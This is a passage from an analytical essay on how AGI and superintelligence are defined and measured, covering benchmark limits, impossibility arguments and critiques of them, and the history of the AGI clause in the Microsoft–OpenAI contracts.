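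The mathematical and software results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. *From AGI to ASI* lists several that AI models produced at great expense, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. AI models also translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

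If these results hold up, they cover far more than a board game does. But different systems produced them, so they do not show what any one system can do. They also come mostly from mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an answer. Developers can use such checks to grade huge numbers of practice attempts, which they cannot do for diplomacy or for comforting a grieving person, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability at either.

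Better evidence would come from one system that beat the best people, and then the best teams, in a wide range of unrelated fields. The people would need a fair amount of time and good tools. Outsiders would have to choose the fields and include those where they expected the system to do worst. As Aguilera Briones points out, performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim usually chooses it. Bostrom's definition would also require a large lead, though the definition by Morris and colleagues would not.

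### When a test runs out of questions

A person who writes a test question normally has to know the answer. Full marks on a test written by hundreds of specialists can therefore show that a system knows more than any one of them, but not that it knows more than all of them combined. Full marks also cannot show how much better the system could have done on harder questions.

A standard formula from educational testing makes this clearer. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

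P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the ability of the person or system and d is the difficulty of the question. Take a test of 100 questions, all with a difficulty of 3. A system with an ability of 3 would get about half of them right. One with an ability of 8 would answer each question correctly 99.3% of the time and get full marks on about half its attempts, while one with an ability of 12 would get full marks on about 99% of attempts. The difference between 8 and 12 is nearly as large as the difference between 3 and 8, but a single perfect score hardly distinguishes the two systems. One mistake in the answer key would cost both of them a mark and make the comparison harder still.

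Some tests already leave little room to measure improvement in later models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a near-perfect score on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Adding new tasks, as Morris and colleagues propose, would postpone the problem. But as long as human testers must know the answers, they will eventually run out of questions that are hard enough.

The choice of test can change how an AI system ranks. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) gives the example of the image generator DALL-E, which could rank near the top because it makes pictures that 99% of people could not draw, or near the bottom because it makes mistakes no person would, such as mutant hands.

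### Evidence beyond human-written tests

Unsolved problems can be used to test for superintelligence without a known answer. Solving one goes beyond what all of humanity has managed on that problem so far, so this test is the most direct comparison with people as a whole. But some problems remain unsolved only because few people have tried them. A developer might also try thousands of problems and publish only the successes, so outsiders need to choose the problems beforehand and count the failures.

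Nobody can run the comparison in *From AGI to ASI*, because it would mean assembling tens of thousands of experts and removing their knowledge of everything learned since 2010. A rough substitute would be to train a model only on material from before 2010 and see how many of the next decade's discoveries, which are already known, it could make. It would be hard to keep every trace of later knowledge out of the training material.

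Contests can measure ability without human opponents. Chess programs kept improving after people could no longer beat them, and their ratings show by how much. Under the usual Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, so a lead of 400 points means about 91%. A stronger program can raise the top of the scale, at least until the best programs only draw with each other.

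Much of what people do has no winner. In a trade negotiation, both sides can gain, and a negotiator who wins every concession may lose the deal. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that "superhuman" is unclear in such games. Its definition requires an AI to outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never to be outperformed in any other, with strategies that experts judge to be at least average. That is a low bar, since a system could pass by winning at chess and drawing every other game.

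Outcomes in the world, such as cured patients or cheaper electricity, are closest to what people want from a superintelligence. But they take years to appear and also depend on money, permission and luck. A good test result is not an adequate substitute for them. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), by the head of Microsoft AI, reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors solved at most about 20%. It gives no figure for teams of specialists. Finding out whether patients would benefit would require comparing similar groups treated with and without the system.

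Proofs are the easiest of these achievements to check. If a system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step, so people can trust a proof that none of them can follow. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, and the computer cannot determine whether the theorem matters. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses the danger that a system free to explore all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems.

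### Is open-endedness essential?

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that any superintelligence must be able to keep making discoveries indefinitely. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products, such as theorems, aircraft designs or game strategies, both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products.

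- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ for which L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the earlier products makes later ones easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because the viewer soon learns the overall pattern and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the viewer continues to be surprised, but the television fails the second condition because earlier channels do not help the viewer predict later ones.

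The argument for calling open-endedness essential is that people build up science and technology through open-ended invention, so a system incapable of it would be worse than people at one of the most important things they do. This is convincing for any definition of superintelligence that includes research, but it shows only that open-endedness is necessary, not that it is sufficient. AlphaGo, for example, could only play Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because during its training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them.

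Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models were not open-ended, because they learned from a fixed collection of data, and an observer who had mastered its patterns would eventually have nothing left to learn. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that newer models can produce things people find novel. But no finite set of results could show that the discoveries will continue indefinitely, as the definition of open-endedness requires, so Hughes and colleagues also define it over a limited period. AdA, an agent trained on games in a simulated world, produced new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to run out.

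The choice of observer causes a more serious difficulty. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse could find a series of aircraft designs novel but could not learn from them. They accept that a system would stop being open-ended for people if they could no longer understand what it produced. A very powerful system could therefore fail a test with human observers that a weaker one would pass. Hughes and colleagues respond that developers should build systems that people can still follow, because people need to understand a system to direct it safely. That is a good aim for designers, but a system does not become less intelligent when people stop understanding it.

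### Could AI pass over the human level?

Since AI abilities are uneven, a system may already be far above people in some respects when its weakest ability reaches human level. Suppose one scale could measure every ability, with 0 as the human level. If a system's weakest ability starts at −3 and its strongest at +4, and all its abilities improve by one unit a year, then after three years the weakest will be at 0 and the strongest at +7.

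If superintelligence requires every ability to be at least D units above the human level, and each ability improves by r units a year, a system becomes superintelligent D/r years after its weakest ability reaches the human level. With D = 2, that takes two years if r = 1 and six months if r = 4. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are.

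Whether this system was ever an AGI depends on whether the definition sets a minimum or a range. If AGI means at least human level in everything, the system qualified after three years, and every superintelligence is also an AGI. If AGI means roughly human level in everything and no higher, the system never qualified, because its strongest abilities were far above human level by the time its weakest reached it. Under that definition, AI could surpass people in every respect without anyone having built an AGI. Keep the Future Human raises the further problem that people differ so much in each ability that there is no single human level to match.

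The claim that no clean example will appear rests on fairly weak assumptions. Even if developers stopped improving the system's strongest ability and worked only on its weaknesses, that ability would still be at +4 when the others caught up. Developers could avoid this by limiting the system, but they would have little commercial reason to.

AI will pass through the human level quickly only if its weakest abilities reach that level and keep improving beyond it at a similar speed. If they stall, perhaps because reliable memory or physical common sense needs a new method, AI might remain superhuman in most fields and inadequate in a few for decades. The example also assumes that a unit of memory can be compared with a unit of arithmetic, which no existing test establishes.

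Copying could shorten the interval even if abilities stopped improving. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold a year. This is rounded down from 11.25, the product of yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithms. If developers could at first run only one human-level system at human speed, at that rate they could run 200,000 after about 5.3 years, enough to do the experts' 200,000 person-years of work in one year. If they started with 1,000, it would take about 2.3 years. This assumes that the growth continues, that it all goes into running copies, and that the copies cooperate as well as the experts would. The DeepMind researchers think current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade.

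### "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence

Two large companies use "superintelligence" to mean something less demanding. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. According to the reporter Hayden Field, he described a tool that "helps you achieve your goals" and "be a better friend to those you care about". PPC Land reports that in a second letter, in August 2026, he contrasted Meta with laboratories that build AI for companies, governments and other institutions.

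In Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence", "personal" describes who will have the technology and what they will use it for, not how capable it must be. An assistant could help people achieve their goals without being better than an expert at anything. Zuckerberg sometimes uses "superintelligence" in a stronger sense, though. TipRanks quotes his 2025 letter as predicting that AI will enable discoveries "that aren't imaginable today".

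Microsoft's version is narrower. Suleyman defines "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems that focus on particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain and have limited autonomy, and he rejects the aim of beating all humans at all tasks. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. By contrast, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a superintelligence as a system that might set its own goals.

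Suleyman also gives the usual meaning, writing that a superintelligence would far exceed human performance at all tasks. His "medical superintelligence" resembles Bostrom's domain-specific kind, but he expects it to diagnose diseases at "expert level", which would not be superhuman if it meant only matching good doctors. Microsoft could therefore achieve its stated aim without building a superintelligence in the sense used by Bostrom, Morris and colleagues or the DeepMind report.

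## Could AGI or superintelligence be impossible, or not well defined at all?

Some critics of AGI say that no machine could ever meet the condition for it, while others say that there is no definite condition to meet. Nobody can consistently make both claims about the same definition, because proving that AGI is impossible requires a definite condition. However, a critic could say that "AGI" is vague in ordinary use and impossible under one strict definition.

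### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most formal argument for impossibility in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour could exist, but claim to prove that nobody could find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

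They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from D, the distribution of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

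In this formula, s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If that power is 2 and n is 100, Dr. Ingenia only has to beat chance by 1 in 10,000, and she does not have to succeed on every attempt.

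The argument has three premises:

1. Building human-like AI from data means solving Dr. Ingenia's problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would provide a fast method for a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.

AI-by-Learning would then have no fast method either. A method is fast, or "tractable", if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For an intractable problem, the running time can double each time the description gets one bit longer. At a billion steps per second, 2⁶⁰ steps take about 37 years and 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years.

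In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives sample questions with yes-or-no answers and is told that either a short, efficient program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on new questions. If one of them did noticeably better than guessing, the solver would know that the perfect program exists.

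Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning between the premises. In the first premise, D is the distribution of human behaviour. The second premise is true only if Dr. Ingenia's method works for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those artificial distributions.

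Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy compares the proof to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that general type are hard in the worst case. He also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout the proof would lead to the conclusion that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which they have done since 2012. The same substitution would also imply that learning whether an image is brighter than average grey is intractable.

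One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the one-way functions used in cryptography, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include the written steps, the behaviour may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret encryption key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but that would not be an interesting limit on AI. He claims only that this proof does not rule out AGI, not that AGI is achievable.

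Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that existing systems cannot meet even the low standard in their theorem, and call them "decoys" that rigorous tests will expose. But language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance. A defender could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, which no finite set of tests can settle. Even a repaired proof would apply only to copying human behaviour. Most definitions of AGI are based on performance, and a machine can play excellent chess without choosing the moves a person would.

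### Can mathematics capture a complex system?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a broader claim that they first made in a 2022 book. They think AGI is impossible by any method, for these reasons:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of that system.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
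3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of the whole behaviour of such a system.

Their reason for the third premise is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases together. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity at time t, then as T grows,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X]

They illustrate the opposite with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 131 times the stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left.

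Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life also does not repeat itself in the way learning requires. A program that has learned from past examples is guaranteed to do well on new ones only if both come from the same distribution. They argue that this condition never holds in human life, because people constantly meet new kinds of situation.

The program could still succeed without a guarantee. Weather forecasts are useful for several days even though the atmosphere is a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such systems can be partly modelled, but hold that intelligence needs the whole system, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain impair thinking. This shows that a brain needs most of its parts, but not that everything intelligent needs the same parts, just as an electric motor runs without the spark plugs that a petrol engine needs.

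They also accept that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. No brain contains a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so coping with an unpredictable world cannot require one. They would have to show that a computer needs such a model even though a brain does not.

Another reply is that a computer could simulate the brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and a brain seems to be one. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that engineers would need to know the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom. They add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of one brain and could not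 forecast an open environment. But a person cannot forecast it either, and a simulation that behaved like an ordinary person would be general enough to meet most definitions of AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will not cope with sequences of words or symbols missing from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots routinely answer questions that nobody has worded the same way before. If the prediction is about new kinds of problem, GPT-6 Astra's success at games it had to work out without instructions is some evidence against it, though those games had fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith discount many benchmark scores because of test errors and leaked answers, but they admit that a faulty test cannot show that the ability is missing.

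### A machine without a mind

Searle's argument against strong AI is sometimes added to this list. Its premises are that a program only manipulates symbols according to their form, that a mind understands what its symbols mean, and that manipulating symbols by form is not enough to produce understanding. If all three are true, running a program is never enough for having a mind. Critics who say that the whole room in Searle's Chinese room thought experiment understands Chinese reject the third premise.

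The premises don't limit what the program can do, whether it answers questions in Chinese or carries out scientific research. The argument therefore doesn't show that AGI is impossible through programming alone unless the definition requires understanding or consciousness. A machine that met the DeepMind or OpenAI definition could do the work without understanding anything, and people would lose the same jobs to it.

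### Is human intelligence general?

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" is too vague a standard of comparison, which is one reason to call AGI undefined. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to calling human-level intelligence "general" at all, because he thinks people are highly specialised. In his view, people are good at dealing with the physical world and with each other, and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they cannot solve.

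In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains, like AI models, are approximately Turing machines and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, let alone become so good at it.

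LeCun answered that the disagreement was mostly about vocabulary. He agreed that a person with unlimited pen and paper could in principle compute anything, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation about vision. If the optic nerve has a million fibres that each carry a 0 or a 1, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to assign a yes or no to every possible pattern. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections that each store 32 bits has 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so it could produce at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of these assignments. The first exponent has more than 300,000 digits and the second has 16, so a brain can represent almost none of the possible assignments.

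This is a good argument against calling people universal. But almost all of those functions have no description shorter than a full list of their answers, and nobody needs to learn them. So Hassabis and LeCun could disagree about whether to call brains "general" even if they agreed about what brains can do.

In a 2026 paper, LeCun and colleagues proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also learn useful skills that people lack. It would specialise as needed and not have to be good at everything from the start. This definition avoids treating the human range of abilities as the natural limit. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, so the goal is no easier to certify than AGI.

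### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often use the theorem that Hassabis accepted to argue that no learning method can be general. David Wolpert and others proved versions of it in the 1990s. The simplest version says that if every possible rule connecting questions to answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on questions outside their training data.

For example, three switches have eight possible settings, and each setting either lights a lamp or does not. Someone tries seven settings, and the lamp comes on every time. Of the 256 possible rules for which settings light the lamp, two fit this evidence, one with the lamp on in the last setting and one with it off. If the two are equally likely, a prediction that the lamp will come on again is no more likely to be right than a prediction that it will stay off.

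In practice, some rules are more likely than others. Objects persist, nearby points in a picture tend to have similar colours, and the same physical laws apply in a kitchen and a factory. A method built around such regularities can do well in many fields, but does badly on patternless problems, which rarely come up. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, a type of program whose structure suits natural images. He adds that learning from experience works because of what our universe happens to be like, so anyone who claims it cannot work needs evidence about the universe as well as mathematics.

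The theorem also applies to people, so if it ruled out useful general learning, it would rule out human learning too. It does rule out a machine that outperforms every other method on all conceivable problems, but few definitions of AGI require one.

### Is AGI relative to a set of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, published in January, concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined unless it specifies the tasks. He writes the claim as

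AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T the family of tasks, μ (mu) the probability of meeting each task, Π (pi) the measure of performance, and B the budget of time, memory and other resources. The system must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, robustness and knowing how likely it is to succeed. For breadth, its performance must reach a threshold θ on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks drawn from μ, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

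This notation is useful because it exposes choices that most definitions leave out, but the theorems based on it prove less than Majumdar claims. To show that AGI is relative, he takes one task the system does well and another it does badly. The system counts as AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does. Neither case tests general ability, so the proof does not show that two reasonable, broad collections of tasks would give different results.

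Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can remove a system's status as AGI, but this is true only of a system already at the failure limit. His proof adds a task that the system fails, and this task must make up a larger share of the collection than δ, the share of failures the definition permits. If δ is 5%, his construction changes more than 5% of the tasks. A system that already failed 1% would lose its status if tasks it fails replaced a little over 4% of the collection.

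His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. Under the theorem, a system fails the robustness condition if some permitted change, such as rewording the instructions, harms its performance on any positive share of tasks. But the condition allows performance to get worse on a share δ of tasks. If δ is 5% and rewording harms performance on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the condition. The last step of the proof works only when δ is zero.

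Majumdar offers two reasons why nobody could certify AGI in general. One is that a finite test might miss a task the system cannot do. His proof again requires that task to be more common than the permitted failure rate. If it makes up at least 5% of the collection, the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 4.99% from one of 5.01% would take a huge number of trials, but this is a normal limit of measurement that also applies to medicines and aircraft parts.

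The other reason is Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no program can decide correctly from the code of every possible program whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. Majumdar's systems have fixed limits on time and memory, so a tester can run one on a task until it finishes or reaches a limit. He therefore needs a further argument to apply Rice's theorem to them.

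Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a single test that is right about every system. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that just counts to ten will stop. Similarly, a cautious test of AGI might never wrongly approve a system, even if it sometimes missed one that qualified.

Majumdar infers that AGI forecasts without a specified set of tasks have no formal meaning. This is fair if the forecaster cannot say what would count as AGI. But many useful words are relative in this way. For example, a watch is waterproof to a certain depth for a certain time, so manufacturers state the depth.

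### What human brains show

The usual reply to claims that AGI is impossible is that people already have general intelligence. Brains are physical objects, and nothing suggests that only evolution can produce an object with their abilities. If so, an artificial system with general ability is physically possible.

This argument works best for definitions based on a single person. Hendrycks and colleagues require the abilities of a well-educated adult who is proficient in every area they test, and some people may come close. The argument supports the DeepMind levels less directly, because hardly any individual would reach the Competent level. Different people's brains show that each skill is possible, but the argument must also assume that one machine could combine them. That seems likely, since a machine could contain a separate part for each skill.

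Going from "physically possible" to "possible on a computer" also takes an extra step, which Landgrebe and Smith dispute. They accept that the mind is physical, so the existence of brains alone does not refute them. The existence of brains does not show that people can build AGI in practice, either. Evolution took billions of years to produce human brains, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle but deny that it is feasible.

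Superintelligence has no comparable example. People who think superintelligence is possible usually start from a human-level machine and argue that engineers could make it faster, copy it or enlarge it.

### Speed, copying and scale

Brain cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip change state billions of times a second. A human-level program might therefore think much faster than a person, given enough hardware. But faster thinking does not shorten the time it takes for a crop to grow or a patient to recover. If w is the share of a project spent waiting for such things and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

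1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 20% of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking 100 times as fast makes the project only about 4.8 times as fast, and no speed of thought could make it more than five times as fast. *From AGI to ASI*, by DeepMind researchers, sets a standard that allows a system about a tenth of the time that human experts take. Speed alone could not meet that standard on any problem where unavoidable waiting takes up more than a tenth of the experts' time. The system would have to get by with fewer experiments, which depends on the quality of its ideas.

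Copying has better support from human history, because groups of scientists achieve things that no individual could. Software is also far easier to duplicate than people. But groups succeed partly because their members differ. If eleven judges each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 92% of the time. If the judges are identical copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. Developers could vary the copies' training or instructions, but nobody knows how independent their mistakes would then be.

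The argument from scale is that larger systems with more computation have more ability, and nothing obliges this trend to stop at the human level. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and people can do far more. But an elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's, so size is clearly not enough. For language models, researchers have found that prediction error often falls with computing power C roughly as

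error = E + a·C^(−b)

where E is an error that cannot be removed and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, halving the removable part of the error would take about a million times as much computation. The formula also measures how well a model predicts text. It does not say what level of prediction would make a model better than the best scientists, or whether any level would.

Together these arguments make superintelligence plausible if human-level software is possible, because they require only modest improvements to software that already works. Chess programs play better than any person, so the human level is not a natural limit in every field. But even a superintelligence could not greatly exceed people at some tasks. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, and no intellect can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all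 domains" allows for some exceptions, but nobody knows whether political forecasting or settling a family quarrel, for example, also has a limit not far above what the best people achieve.

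## What happened when contracts and governments relied on these words?

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the rules for deciding this at least twice, then replaced them with fixed dates in April 2026. In September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI, so in official documents the term now covers ordinary software such as spam filters.

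### What AGI would have ended

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) begins *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* with OpenAI's announcement of the deal. OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

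The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses almost the same wording, but with "systems" in the plural. The difference could have mattered in a dispute, because several specialised models might together have met the charter's definition while none of them met the contract's. The contract also left "humans" and "most" as vague as the charter did.

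OpenAI used to explain the clause on its website. Fortune (2024) quotes the site as saying that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". On this wording, Microsoft would have had no right to the AGI system but could have kept using earlier models. Press accounts often described a bigger loss. For example, heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reports that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technologies once OpenAI reached AGI.

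According to heise online, the clause's stated purpose was to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. Letting OpenAI's board decide made some sense for that purpose, because the board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. But the power to end a partner's rights is also worth a lot of money. By 2024, according to a person familiar with the negotiations, OpenAI executives had come to see the clause as a way to get a better contract.

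### A definition worth $100 billion

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more specific definition of AGI. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

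Heise online describes the condition as a model that generates $100 billion in profit, but the quoted wording of the documents requires only the ability to generate it. An accountant can check whether a company has made a profit, but judging whether its systems could make one requires a forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have made very different forecasts. At the time, OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make no annual profit until 2029.

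The profit condition is weak as a definition of intelligence because a product can make billions without being intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out with the iPhone. It is easier to understand as a financial term. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and those caps totalled roughly $100 billion, so OpenAI could not use AGI to end its obligations to investors until it was able to pay them everything they were owed. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine had already imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, sending the investors a cheque for their capped return and saying goodbye.

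It is unclear how much Microsoft would have lost even then. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That account is hard to reconcile with the explanation on OpenAI's website.

### Who gains from a declaration?

OpenAI's board could decide that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI would benefit from that decision. This became a problem in 2025. According to OODA Loop's summary of a press report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the AGI clause. Each side's opinion matched its financial interest. Both may have been sincere, but the definition was too vague for evidence to show who was right.

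Some contracts avoid this problem by relying on an outside measurement. A catastrophe bond, for example, can pay an insurer when an earthquake exceeds a stated magnitude, as measured by a seismological agency with no stake in the bond. The insurer gains from a high reading but can't influence it. There is no agreed scale for AGI, and no agency that everyone trusts to apply one.

A simple model shows what an outside judge can and cannot do. Suppose a company gains G if others accept its declaration of AGI and loses C if they reject it, perhaps through legal costs and embarrassment. If p is the chance of acceptance, declaring AGI pays on average when

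pG > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (G + C)

If the company decides alone, its chance of acceptance (p) is 1, and any gain is enough to justify making the claim. With an outside judge, p depends on the evidence. But if acceptance would bring the company $10 billion (G) and rejection would cost it $1 billion (C), it should still make the claim whenever p is more than 1 in 11. It would need a better than even chance only if rejection cost as much as acceptance would bring. An independent judge therefore makes a false verdict less likely, but does little to discourage weak claims unless rejection is expensive.

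The other party, which would lose its rights, has reason to dispute even a well-supported declaration. If only one company can start the process, it can also decline to declare AGI if it later has more to lose than to gain from doing so. Fortune suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might be avoiding the term because it had become so loaded, and that it might keep its progress quiet and then announce AGI suddenly.

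### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. They announced in a joint statement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could no longer settle the question by itself.

The agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights when AGI arrived. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

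Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, which slightly reduced the conflict. If a verdict of AGI saved OpenAI a dollar of revenue share, Microsoft would lose that dollar but have a claim on about 27 cents of it as a shareholder, leaving it about 73 cents worse off, ignoring tax.

The joint statement sets different end points for three terms. Exclusive rights last "until Artificial General Intelligence", with no mention of who decides when that is. Revenue sharing lasts until the panel verifies AGI. Microsoft could pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so "prior to AGI being declared", its models had to stay within limits on computing power. Read literally, this wording would have let OpenAI lift those limits by declaring AGI before the panel had met, even if the panel later rejected the claim. The full contract may deal with this,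 but the published summary does not.

The statement did not specify the test or name the panel's members. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* accepts that outside experts are better than a company's own word, but asks who would choose them. Researchers such as Agüera y Arcas and Marcus disagree about whether AGI already exists, so whoever appointed the panel would largely decide its verdict. Such a panel can remove a financial conflict of interest, but its members would still have to decide what "most economically valuable work" means before applying it.

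The heads of both companies had little respect for the term their contract depended on. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier, and that Nadella had been dismissive of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would rather aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would "define what that means" when the time came. That goal is narrower than AGI, but if OpenAI chooses the criterion after seeing the system, outsiders will have the same reason to distrust a claim of success.

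### From AGI to fixed dates

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft assured people in a joint statement that their relationship had not changed. The statement included the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026).

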